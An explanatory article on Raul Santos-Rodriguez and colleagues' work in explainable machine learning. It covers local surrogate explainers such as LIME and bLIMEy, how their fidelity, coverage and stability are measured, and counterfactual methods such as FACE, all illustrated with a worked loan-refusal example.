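# Raul Santos-Rodriguez on explaining machine learning models and evaluating the explanations

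## What it means to explain a model's prediction

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) trace it to the 1990s, or to the 1970s if one counts expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Interest revived in the 2010s, as models trained on data began to affect decisions in banking, justice, hiring and school admissions.

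Raul Santos-Rodriguez is Professor of Data Science and Intelligent Systems at the University of Bristol and academic co-director of the Bristol Digital Futures Institute. He applies machine learning in fields including healthcare, remote sensing and music (University of Bristol staff page, *Professor Raul Santos-Rodriguez*). He also held a Turing AI Fellowship, a UK government research award, from January 2021 to December 2025 (University of Bristol, *8032 EPSRC Turing AI Fellowship*). He nearly always writes about explanation with others. Kacper Sokol and Rafael Poyiadzi, both at Bristol when the work began, are the first authors of most of the papers on method. Alexander Hepburn, a research fellow in machine learning, and Peter Flach, Bristol's Professor of Artificial Intelligence since 2003, are frequent co-authors. Jeffrey Clark leads the more recent work with hospital clinicians.

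A single example can illustrate most of the ideas in this work. A woman applies for a loan. She earns £30,000 a year, owes £12,000 and has been in her job for two years. The bank runs these figures through a model trained on past customers, which outputs "decline".

A model is a black box to someone who can see its inputs and outputs but not its internals. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, write such a model as a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns 0 or 1. An outsider can enter any $x$ and observe $f(x)$. The model may be a black box because it is secret, though its owner's engineers can read it, or because it is too complicated for anyone to understand. Sokol and Flach take that distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, and add that opacity comes in degrees and depends on who is looking. Most people can follow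 a decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no tests, when it has a handful of branches, but not as it grows. Models get complicated quickly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained what they considered a small neural network, with 941 adjustable weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student.

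A post-hoc method explains a model after training, without changing it. The bank keeps its black box and adds a separate explainer. Many explainers need only inputs and outputs, so the same tool works on any model, which is much of the reason they are popular. Rudin proposes building a readable model in the first place, which is a serious option for loan decisions. Loan records are a table with named columns, and Sokol and Flach agree that readable models should come first for this kind of data, since they have matched the accuracy of black boxes. The case for post-hoc methods is stronger where nobody can replace an existing model, or where the inputs are images or sound, on which neural networks have the advantage.

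The person who receives an explanation is the explainee. An engineer looking for a bug in the bank's model is one explainee and the applicant is another, and an explanation that helps the engineer may be useless to the applicant. Telling her that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger would be just as useless, even if it were true of the model. Sokol and Flach define explainability as insight that leads to understanding, and say that understanding depends on what the explainee already knows. They cite an experiment in which people without technical training looked at an accurate drawing of a decision tree and assumed that the test at the top must be the most important, which is not always true. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for healthcare*, Clark complains that existing work often targets developers when the people who must act on the output are clinicians.

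### Different questions about one refusal

The applicant might have several questions. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) contrasts "Why has my loan been declined?" with "What do I need to do for my loan to be accepted?" *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes asking why a model chose class A from asking why it chose A and not B.

If the bank can only approve or decline a loan, "why declined?" and "why declined and not approved?" mean much the same thing. They differ if the bank can also offer, say, a smaller loan at a higher rate. The applicant's income might have ruled out the full loan, while a missed payment last spring ruled out the smaller one. An answer to "why declined?" that blends the two reasons would miss what she was asking. People generally prefer explanations that draw such a contrast, according to Tim Miller's review of the social science of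 explanation, which Sokol and Flach rely on heavily.

Wachter and colleagues approached the matter from the side of the person affected, and asked what an explanation should let that person do. They gave three aims:

1. to understand why the model reached the decision;
2. to have grounds for contesting it;
3. to see what would have to change for a better result next time, assuming that the model stays the same.

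They were writing about the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which they read as offering little support for any of these aims. Their more lasting point is that none of them requires describing the model's internal logic.

Different kinds of explanation suit different questions. A weighted list of the factors that counted for and against her addresses "why declined?" and so serves the aim of understanding. A short set of conditions ("debts above £10,000 and income below £35,000") shows where the outcome changes, which is closer to what someone asking "why this and not that?" wants. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the model to give another result. In Wachter and colleagues' example, an applicant earning £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. This addresses both "why this and not that?" and the question of what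 to do next.

Wachter and colleagues hold that counterfactuals serve all three aims, and *FACE* repeats this before criticising how existing methods compute them. The claim looks strongest for changing the result. It holds up fairly well for contesting the result. If the applicant earns £46,000 but the bank recorded £30,000, the counterfactual shows her that the error mattered. The claim is weaker for understanding, because one counterfactual reveals only some of what the decision depended on. Wachter and colleagues concede this in the case of race. If the nearest counterfactual changes the applicant's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but if it leaves race unchanged, race may still have played a part.

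### Fitting a readable model around one applicant

The usual way to get a list of weighted factors out of a black box is to fit a surrogate, a simple, readable model that imitates the complicated one. A global surrogate imitates the black box over all possible applicants, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one applicant. Local imitation is much easier, just as a straight line can follow a short stretch of a winding river but not its whole course.

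Poyiadzi and colleagues set out the procedure for a local surrogate in four steps, and count LIME and at least four other published methods as versions of it. On the loan it goes like this (the figures are invented):

1. **Sample.** Generate a couple of thousand imaginary applicants who resemble the real one. One earns £28,500 and owes £12,000, another earns £31,000 and owes £9,000, and so on.
2. **Label.** Run every imaginary applicant through the bank's model and record the output, either approve/decline or, if the model gives one, a probability of approval.
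3. **Weight.** Give each imaginary applicant a weight according to how close they are to the real one. This step is optional.
4. **Fit.** Train a readable model on the imaginary applicants, with the bank's outputs as the answers to reproduce, so that a mismatch on a close neighbour costs more than a mismatch on a distant one.

LIME computes the weight in step 3 as $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the real applicant $x$ and the imaginary one $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how fast influence fades. With $\sigma=1$, a neighbour at distance 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.78 and one at distance 2 gets about 0.02. Step 4 then looks for the simple model $g$ that makes

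$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible. The applicant's actual repayment record, or anyone else's, appears nowhere in this sum. The surrogate learns to copy the bank's model, mistakes included.

Suppose the bank's model gives her a 38% chance of approval. The fitted $g$ is a weighted sum in which each extra £1,000 of income adds 1.5 percentage points, each extra £1,000 of debt subtracts 3, and each extra year in the job adds 1. Those weights are the explanation, and they show that for applicants similar to her, debt and income affect the result, while job tenure hardly matters.

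A weight depends on its feature's unit. Measuring income in pounds instead of thousands turns a weight of 1.5 into 0.0015, which looks negligible. Sokol and colleagues therefore insist on putting all the features on one scale before comparing their weights. The model's outputs also have to vary across the sample, because if it declines all the imaginary applicants with much the same probability, there is nothing to fit. The weights describe only applicants similar to her, so working out her chance on £45,000 calls for a counterfactual. Multiplying 1.5 by 15 and adding the result to 38 gives about 60%, but applicants on £45,000 may have been too different from her to count for much in the fit.

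Wachter and colleagues doubted in 2017 that local surrogates were much use to people like her. They found that these models could give widely varying estimates of a factor's importance even with only one factor, and they saw no clear use for them beyond debugging by experts.

### LIME and its switches

The best-known local surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin developed it at the University of Washington and described it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means it treats any model as a black box. LIME's main addition to the local surrogate approach was a way to handle images and text.

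Income and debt are easy for a person to understand. But an image classifier takes in thousands of pixels with three colour values each, and a language classifier may work on long strings of numbers that stand for words. A person couldn't make sense of weights on those inputs, so LIME first translates the input into parts that a person can recognise and gives each part a switch that marks it as present or absent.

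For text, the parts are words. Say the bank also classifies what applicants write under "purpose of loan", and our applicant wrote "repaying an old gambling debt". LIME represents this phrase as (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), with a 1 for each word that is present. The vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) is the same phrase without "gambling". LIME makes many such variants by removing words at random, turns each back into text, runs it through the classifier and fits a weighted sum to the results. If the probability of refusal falls whenever "gambling" is missing, that word gets a large weight.

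For images, the parts are super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and LIME switches one off by greying it out. Even twenty patches give about a million on-off combinations, so LIME tries a random sample of them. It also caps the number of words or patches in the final explanation, because a list of hundreds would be too long to understand.

LIME treats tables similarly. By default, it cuts each numerical column into bands, so the applicant's income becomes a yes-or-no feature for "between £25,000 and £35,000". Sokol and colleagues point out that the weight on that feature compares being inside the band with being outside it. That comparison groups people on £20,000 with people on £50,000, so it is probably not the one the applicant has in mind.

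Someone who knows the subject can use LIME to expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages as about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier's predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the message headers, which could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

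### Clear explanations that are wrong

The explanation in the newsgroup case was alarming, so people had a reason to look further. They have no such reason when an explanation is plausible, even though it can be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model relies on the tint of the whole picture, which no set of patches can express, but LIME will still highlight some patches. They also accept that if a black box is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that represents it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the weighted sum matches the black box on the sampled points and showing users the result.

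Some inaccuracy is harmless. Sokol and Flach mention the underground map, which distorts distance and scale but still gets people to the right station. But an explainee who sees only the explanation cannot tell a useful simplification from a false account, and may not think to ask. Sokol and Flach warn that the mere presence of an explanation can convince people, even if it is false or meaningless. They point to the Copy Machine study, a psychology experiment in which people let a stranger with a few pages jump the queue for a photocopier almost as readily for an empty reason as for a real one.

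Suppose the bank's model rejected the applicant mostly because of her postcode, but a poorly fitted surrogate attributed the decision mainly to her debts. The explanation she receives is short, sensible and consistent with common beliefs about loans. She has no grounds to contest it, so she spends two years paying off the £12,000 and applies again with the same postcode.

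## Simple stand-in models and how faithful they are

Nobody told the applicant that her surrogate fitted badly, and she would have struggled to find out. LIME comes as a single package with its choices already made, and in 2019 a user who wanted different ones often had to edit the source code. In *bLIMEy* (short for "build LIME yourself"), Sokol and colleagues took the package apart. They treated LIME as one member of a family of surrogate explainers with three replaceable parts, and published code for combining them:

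1. The interpretable representation translates the input into features that a person can read, such as words, image patches or income bands. Tables can do without it.
2. Data sampling produces the imaginary neighbours, which then go through the black box.
3. Explanation generation fits a readable model to the neighbours and turns that model into an explanation.

A choice in one part can cause trouble in another, and LIME's handling of tables is their main example.

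### Turning bands back into numbers

By 2019 several researchers had noticed that LIME could explain one prediction differently on different runs. Sokol and colleagues located a cause that the others had missed, in the way LIME represents tables. Their example has two numerical features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. LIME cuts the first at 2 and 7 and the second at 0, which gives five yes-or-no columns. The point (4, 2) becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 1):

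| | $x_1<2$ | $2\le x_1<7$ | $7\le x_1$ | $x_2<0$ | $0\le x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

LIME keeps only the two columns with a 1, which are the bands that contain the point. A sampled neighbour gets a 1 in a column if it falls in the same band and a 0 if it doesn't. So (5, −1) becomes (1, 0), while (1, 3) and (9, 3) both become (0, 1), although one lies below the first band and the other above it. As with the income band, the weight on the first column only shows whether being between 2 and 7, rather than outside that range, counts for or against this classification, not what would happen if $x_1$ rose from 4 to 5.

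The randomness enters when LIME turns the sampled bands back into numbers, which it must do because the black box accepts only numbers. LIME draws each number at random from a bell curve fitted to the band and clipped at the band's edges. The band from 2 to 7 might become 2.6 on one run and 6.3 on the next. If the black box's prediction changes at 5, the same neighbour gets different labels on the two runs, and the surrogate's weights shift. Text and images don't have this problem, because each pattern of switches corresponds to exactly one altered text or picture.

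For tabular data, the remedy is to sample numbers first and sort them into bands afterwards. This makes sampling harder, because the samples must stay close to the point being explained and still include cases where the black box gives a different answer. On the Iris data, a standard set of flower measurements, two samplers based on the normal distribution had difficulty reaching the nearest boundary between classes. Fixing the random seed makes an explanation exactly repeatable, but it still depends on a single random draw, which may be a poor one.

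The choice of readable model matters too. Sokol and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, on the half-moons data, an artificial set of points in two interlocking crescents. Near one point, a linear surrogate gave the two features weights of −1.10 and 0.69 and put part of one crescent in the wrong class. A decision tree followed the boundary better and produced a rule that a person can use, which assigns the point to the blue class if the first feature is at most 0.265 or the second is above 0.609. They chose a point near a complicated boundary, so the comparison shows that a tree can do better, but not how often it does.

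### Fidelity, complexity and coverage

Swapping parts is useful only to someone who can tell which surrogate is better. Poyiadzi and colleagues judge surrogates on three properties.

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the black box. For a model that answers yes or no, the researchers measure the share of sampled points on which the two agree, both overall and separately for the yeses and the noes. The separate figures help catch a surrogate that agrees often but explains nothing. If the bank's model declines 95 of 100 neighbours, a surrogate that declines everybody agrees with it 95% of the time overall, but on none of the approvals.

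Complexity is how hard the surrogate is to read. For a tree, it is measured by the depth and the number of leaves (the end points where the tree gives an answer). For a weighted sum, it is the number of features with non-zero weights.

Coverage is the size of the region the surrogate is meant to describe. A local surrogate gives up coverage to gain fidelity and simplicity. In one of their examples, a tree of depth 5 with seven leaves agreed with the black box on 92% of points across the full range of the data. Over part of that range, they argue, a tree of the same size could match or beat 92%, or a smaller tree could equal it.

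A surrogate that covers only incomes from £29,990 to £30,010 could be simple and almost perfectly faithful, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. Between two surrogates of equal fidelity and complexity, Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore prefer the one with more coverage. In practice, somebody has to fix one or two of these three properties and see what is possible for the rest. The bank could ask for the most faithful weighted sum of three features within a given distance of the applicant, or for the widest region where such a sum agrees with the model 90% of the time.

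### A weight that changes sign

To see how coverage affects an explanation, Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on the half-moons data and chose one point to explain. They drew a circle around it (a sphere when there are more than two features), sampled 2,000 points evenly inside and fitted a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability. They then repeated this with three smaller circles. The first feature's weight was positive in the widest circle but negative in the next. Fidelity improved as the circle shrank, until the two smallest circles gave almost the same weights and scores.

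An unlucky sample could produce such a reversal, so they also fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample. Each sample had only 200 points, to make any variation easier to see. As the radius grew, the average weight still went from negative to positive, fidelity fell, and the refits differed slightly more from one another. The reversal therefore comes from the radius. Near the radius where the average weight crosses zero, though, a single refit could easily give a weight of either sign.

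A simple stand-in model can give opposite reasons depending on the region it covers. Suppose the bank's model approves people with very large debts because most such people in its training data were homeowners who kept up their mortgage payments. Among applicants similar to ours, another £1,000 of debt lowers the chance of approval, but the best straight line across all debts from nothing to £300,000 slopes upwards. Both are fair summaries of the model, so a reader can't interpret the weight on debt without knowing which region it covers. If our applicant is thinking of paying off £2,000, she needs the first summary, while a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats people in debt may need the second.

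Poyiadzi and colleagues propose that users look at a range of radii instead of trusting a preset one. Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues likewise argue in *MASALA* that a single region size is inadequate. Looking at a range of radii seems right for an analyst, who can then see whether a weight keeps its sign or flips. A weight that keeps its sign over a wide range deserves more confidence than one that flips.

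The evidence for it is thin, however. Most of the experiments use artificial data with two features, where a plot shows the whole model anyway. A further test on a diabetes dataset fits the pattern, with smaller regions allowing fewer features without losing fidelity. No users took part. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge that a sphere is a generic choice of region, that data with many features needs larger samples and that hundreds of refits take a lot of computation. Their measure of complexity doesn't account for a chart of weights against radius being harder to read than a list of three weights, and the loan applicant may not welcome the chart.

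### Methods that answer different questions

The centre of the region can be chosen, as well as its size. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) argues for finding the part of the boundary that matters for the prediction and sampling there instead of around the person. In its experiments, this markedly improved local fidelity. Sokol and colleagues objected that the comparison used LIME with its bands switched off, so the gain may not carry over to LIME as most people run it.

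*On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compares six such methods and finds that each tests the black box on different inputs. LIME scatters points around the case being explained, while PALEX replaces some of the case's values with values from real records. All six methods are meant to explain a prediction, but because they collect different information, their explanations are generally not comparable.

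The best-known alternative to LIME is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. SHAP divides the gap between this prediction and the average prediction among the features. Its results can seem to contradict LIME's. Suppose the local surrogate's weights for our applicant (1.5 for income, −3 for debt and 1 for time in the job) match the bank's model exactly, and the average customer earns £36,000, owes £8,000 and has three years in the job and a 60% chance. SHAP gives our applicant's income $1.5\times(30-36)=-9$ points, her debt −12 and her time in the job −1, which together lower her chance from the average 60% to 38%. Both explanations are correct. Income is positive in LIME's because earning more would raise her chance, and negative in SHAP's because she earns less than average.

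The conflict is harder to resolve on real models. Poyiadzi and colleagues picked one person at random from Adult, a public dataset of census records, and explained a random forest's prediction for that person with LIME and with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a surrogate. The explanations conflicted, though one case cannot show how often this happens. Nobody can tell from the two outputs how much of the conflict comes from the methods answering different questions and how much from error, since KernelSHAP relies on approximations, such as assuming that the features are independent.

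They criticize the field for proposing solutions before defining the problem, and want researchers to start from what the person receiving the explanation needs. A customer refused credit may want to know how she differs from similar customers who got it, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination. The bank answers neither question if it just shows whichever explanation looks more sensible.

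### Repeating LIME and ranking the features

Even with a single method, someone who sees the explanation from one run can't tell whether the next run would give the same one. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) proposed running LIME many times, each time on a new sample of neighbours. They rank the features in each run from lowest weight to highest, so that all the runs share a common scale. They then report each feature's average rank and a score for how closely the runs agree on its rank. A score near 1 means strong agreement, about 0.5 means the ranks are spread evenly, and near 0 means the runs are split between opposite ends of the ranking.

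They also report agreement over all the features together. One of their measures is Kendall's coefficient of concordance,

$$W=\frac{12\,S}{K^2(M^3-M)},$$

where $K$ is the number of runs, $M$ is the number of features, and $S$ measures how unequal the features' rank totals are (add up each feature's ranks, subtract the mean total, square the results and sum them). $W$ is 1 if all the runs give the same ranking and 0 if the rank totals are equal. Suppose we run LIME three times on the loan. Two runs rank debt lowest, then time in the job, then income, and the third run swaps the last two. The rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, with a mean of 6, so $S=9+1+4=14$ and $W=168/216\approx0.78$. The runs agree completely about debt and disagree about the other two.

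Schulz and colleagues added a second source of disagreement. Their black box was a group of five neural networks, and they could take each prediction from a randomly chosen member, so that the explanation also reflected the model's own uncertainty. On one photograph divided into eight patches, 100 runs of LIME made it fairly clear which patch mattered most and which least, but not how to order the rest. A single run would have ranked all eight patches without showing the user that part of the order was uncertain.

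Sampling more neighbours per run increased the agreement between runs. Adding more runs made the estimate of agreement steadier but did not increase the agreement itself, as one would expect, since extra runs only measure it. Reporting the uncertainty lets a user reject an explanation that is too uncertain, though the user has to choose the threshold. Schulz and colleagues tested the scores on image and film-review classifiers, but not with people making that choice.

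### Stable and still unfaithful

An explanation can get a perfect score on this test and still be wrong. Suppose the bank's model adds a few points for income and fewer for time in the job, but subtracts forty points from anyone who owes between £8,000 and £16,000. Our applicant owes £12,000, in the middle of that range. Neighbours who owe much more or much less score higher than she does, so the best straight line through them is flat, and debt gets a weight of about zero. With enough neighbours, every run of LIME gives debt that weight, and $W$ comes out at 1. She would conclude that debt hardly matters, although it lowered her score by forty points. A fidelity score would reveal the error, because the surrogate misses the forty-point drop.

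The same caution applies to stability when the input changes. In *Explainers in the Wild*, Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) compared 70 photographs with versions distorted by blur, noise, fog or compression, keeping only the pairs for which an image classifier gave the same top two answers. The explanations could still differ greatly, partly because a distortion changes how the software divides the picture into patches. Standard LIME weights the surrogate's neighbours by closeness, which it judges by which patches are switched off. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez replaced that with measures modelled on human vision. The average distance between the two explanations in a pair fell from 1,181 to 739 with one measure and 756 with another, though the results varied widely between pairs.

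The explanations became more alike, but Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez did not set out to judge whether they became better. Their distance measure also depends on the size of the weights, so an explainer that shrank all its weights would score well. In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022), Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues gave a reason to expect some gain in quality. Pictures with greyed-out patches look unlike the photographs a classifier learned from, so its predictions on them may be a poor guide to how it classifies real photographs. On artificial data with two features, they found that the closer the sampled neighbours were to the real data, the closer the surrogate was to one fitted to real data.

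*ABLE* (2025) lists stability and fidelity as distinct requirements of a local explanation. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores each separately, along with whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

### How researchers score fidelity now

Researchers have not settled on one fidelity score. A common choice is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_z (f(z)-g(z))^2}{\sum_z (f(z)-\bar f)^2},$$

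where $f$ is the black box, $g$ the surrogate and $\bar f$ the black box's average output over the sampled neighbours. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative value means that the surrogate does worse than always guessing the average. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), an applied study of energy systems, uses the average $R^2$ over all test cases. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), which proposes more flexible surrogates to raise fidelity, instead reports the typical size of the error, over 50,000 sampled points. The two scores can disagree. If the bank's model gives every neighbour between 37% and 39%, a surrogate that always answers 38% is never off by more than a point, yet its $R^2$ is about zero. Other measures leave the surrogate's predictions aside and remove the features that an explanation marks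 as important, to see whether the black box's performance changes. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists four further fidelity metrics in use.

Fidelity scores depend on the points used to compute them. LIME gives distant neighbours little weight when fitting the stand-in model, so a score that counts all neighbours equally penalises errors that had little effect on the fit. Clifford, Erskine and colleagues (2023) addressed this kind of mismatch in *Reconciling Training and Evaluation Objectives in Location Agnostic Surrogate Explainers*. Fidelity also tends to rise as the region covered by the stand-in model shrinks, so a high score is weak evidence if the coverage isn't stated.

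This makes it hard to say how much progress the field has made since 2019. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) surveyed dozens of LIME variants, including bLIMEy. Many of the variants aim to improve fidelity or stability. About half had no public code, so many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME from 2016. These papers also reported only some of the available measures. Beating the original LIME does not show which variant a practitioner should use. Knab and colleagues call for an evaluation framework specific to LIME.

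In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) propose applying the logic of bLIMEy to testing. They want explainers to be tested as software is, first each component alone, then the components in combination, then the finished product. Numerical tests would check whether the surrogate is correct, and tests with people would assess how its output is presented. A single test of the whole system can miss a fault, because people may like and understand an explanation whose content is false. Sokol and Vogt consider an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous, and a correct but ineffective one merely a wasted effort.

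More fundamentally, an explanation can score well on both fidelity and stability and still be uninformative. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give the example of an "explanation" that just repeats the model's output, which is perfectly faithful but useless. Their stricter test starts with all the models that the bank might be using, given what we know, and keeps those that give the same output as the real one for this applicant. It then keeps only those for which she would also get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step leaves a less flexible set of models, as measured by how well the set can fit random labels.

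By that test, many popular explanations fail on complex models. Günther and colleagues prove this for explanations that give the model's slope at a single point, which is how they interpret LIME. We can bend any smooth model in a tiny area around the applicant until its slope there matches the explanation, without changing it anywhere else. So if we know only that the model is smooth, we can't learn from the slope how it treats anyone else, even someone very similar. The proof applies less directly to LIME with a wide neighbourhood, since a tiny bend would barely affect the fit. Günther and colleagues expect many of their results to extend to averages over small neighbourhoods.

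They also show two ways to make the slope informative. One is to guarantee that the model is simple, meaning that its slopes are limited and change slowly. The other is to supply a region with the explanation and guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly within it. This second guarantee is close to what Poyiadzi and colleagues wanted from coverage, but it is stricter. Refitting surrogates at several radii can suggest that a weight holds over a region, but the proof requires it to hold at every point there. Our applicant cannot check that from outside, so the bank would have to vouch for it.

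## Counterfactual explanations that a person can act on

The woman whose loan the bank declined may care less about the weight on her debts than about what to do next. Wachter and colleagues would look for the smallest change to her record that gets her approved. Their method keeps the model $f$ fixed and searches for an altered record $x'$ by solving

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),$$

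where $y'$ is the output she wants and $d(x,x')$ is the distance from her present record $x$. The software solves this repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to $y'$. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions, which the bank could offer her as alternatives.

The result depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a customer and the median customer, and add up the results. Suppose the typical gap is £8,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, and that either £15,000 more income or £6,000 less debt would get her the loan. The raise has a distance of 15/8, or about 1.9, and the repayment has a distance of 6/4, or 1.5, so the method selects the repayment.

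A poor choice of distance can give absurd answers. On the law school data, Wachter and colleagues asked what would bring a strong student's predicted result down to the average. With plain squared distance, the answer included a grade average of −1.6. With the scaled distance, the student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the entrance exam score changed, from 48 to 32.4.

The formula does not account for whether a person could make the change. Wachter and colleagues knew that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, and that it matters whether a person can change a feature and how likely that change is in real life. They left these refinements to whoever applies the method.

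### Targets that nobody can reach

In *FACE* (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), Poyiadzi and colleagues raise two objections to the nearest-point approach. First, the target may resemble no real case. A life insurer's model might approve an imaginary applicant who has a severe disability and does a lot of sport, so the explanation tells a disabled applicant to do more sport. Second, the target may be realistic but out of reach. Many people earn twice as much as a low-skilled mortgage applicant, but telling him to double his salary is little help if he would need new skills first. Poyiadzi and colleagues call such advice impractical and sometimes "outright offensive".

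They also worried about advice that leads people into regions with few training examples, where classifiers tend to be less reliable, especially close to the boundary between two classes. Someone who follows such advice may get the loan and then default on it.

Santos-Rodriguez and his colleagues prefer a counterfactual that lies among many real cases and can be reached from the applicant's case through a chain of real cases, even if another counterfactual is closer.

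### How FACE finds a route

FACE treats past customers as points on a map and looks for a cheap route from the applicant to someone the model approves:

1. **Link.** Join every two customers whose records are closer than a threshold $\epsilon$.
2. **Prune.** Drop the links that break the user's conditions. The bank can rule out any change of sex or any fall in age, and the applicant can add conditions of her own, such as not getting divorced.
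3. **Price.** Give each remaining link a cost, which is its length times a function of how common records are around its midpoint. The experiments use minus the logarithm, so the cost is $w_{ij}=-\log \hat p\left(\tfrac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\cdot\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated density of the data.
4. **Pick targets.** Keep the customers whom the model approves with enough confidence and who have enough similar customers around them.
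5. **Search.** Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the cheapest route through a network, to reach the cheapest of these targets.

The paper's pseudocode, read literally, keeps the links that break the conditions. This must be a slip, since the text describes removing them.

Suppose our applicant could reach one target in a single hop of length 1, through a region where the density is 0.05. That hop has a weight of $-\ln(0.05)\times 1\approx 3.0$. Another target takes three hops of length 0.5, through a region where the density is 0.6, and their total weight is $3\times 0.5\times(-\ln 0.6)\approx 0.77$. FACE picks the second target, although the route to it is 50% longer.

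The threshold $\epsilon$ matters because FACE checks the density only at the midpoint of a link. A long link can cross two empty stretches and still get a low weight if its midpoint falls where the data is dense. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on FACE, computes the weight as an integral along the whole line, so an empty stretch anywhere on it counts.

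### What the tests cover

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on two kinds of data, one of them an artificial set with two features. On that set, they required the model to be at least 75% confident about the target and loosened the distance threshold in stages. With one way of estimating density, a threshold of 0.25 produced no counterfactual, 0.50 produced one they called "good" and 2 produced one they called "bad". Two other ways of building the network gave the same sequence. A user therefore has to find a threshold loose enough to produce a counterfactual but tight enough to avoid a bad one, and on data with many features there is no plot to show whether a counterfactual is good or bad.

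Poyiadzi and colleagues also applied FACE to handwritten digits, linking each image to its 50 nearest neighbours and searching for a route from a zero to an eight. For two starting images, the route passed through a series of gradually changing zeros before it reached an eight. This illustrates a dense path well, but it doesn't test whether a person could act on the suggested changes. The experiments included no loan or insurance records and no human participants. The researchers left for future work whether the suggested changes match the changes that really happen.

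In 2021, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues benchmarked 11 methods, including FACE, in the software library *CARLA*. For each target, they measured the share of the five closest real records that the model also classified favourably. On a public credit dataset with a neural network as the model, the share was 98% or 99% for two versions of FACE and 58% for Wachter and colleagues' method. On the Adult census data, it was 60% or 65% against 23%. But DiCE, which looks for several varied counterfactuals and doesn't use density, scored 90% on the credit data and 71% on Adult, so FACE is not the only method that finds targets close to favourably classified records.

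FACE did badly on other measures. On the credit data, where age was the only feature that had to stay fixed, its targets nearly always had a different age from the applicant's. This is a flaw in the implementation more than the idea, because CARLA's version of FACE could hold only yes-or-no features fixed. A more basic weakness is that a typical FACE target on this dataset included eight or nine unnecessary changes, compared with six or seven for Wachter and colleagues' method. A FACE target is a real customer, who will differ from the applicant in many ways that have nothing to do with the loan, so the applicant would need someone to tell her which differences matter.

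Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) compared 27 methods in *RecourseBench*, using up to 50 refused people per dataset. On credit data with a neural network, FACE's targets were closer to real records than those of Wachter and colleagues' method (an average distance of 0.148 against 0.213), but almost three times as far from the applicant (0.470 against 0.165). FACE found a working counterfactual for 90% of people with the neural network and 86% with a linear model. But on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, Wachter and colleagues' method had targets closer to real records than FACE's when the model was linear.

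Both benchmarks score only the target and not the route to it. The route is FACE's main addition, so the second objection to nearest-point counterfactuals remains largely untested. The first objection is now widely accepted. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), whose *CEL* benchmark covers 14 methods but not FACE, accept that a small change and the right prediction are often not enough for a realistic explanation.

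### A crowded path is not always open

FACE relies on the assumption that a person can follow a route through many real cases. But each case on the route is usually a different person, recorded once. The data might include customers earning £30,000, £34,000 and £38,000 even if nobody has moved from one salary to the next.

In the mortgage example, many people earn each salary between the low-skilled applicant's and double that amount, so the path from one to the other is dense. If the lender's data include qualifications, FACE's path may pass through people who gained some. If they don't, the path can consist only of small pay rises, which still amounts to the bad advice to double his salary.

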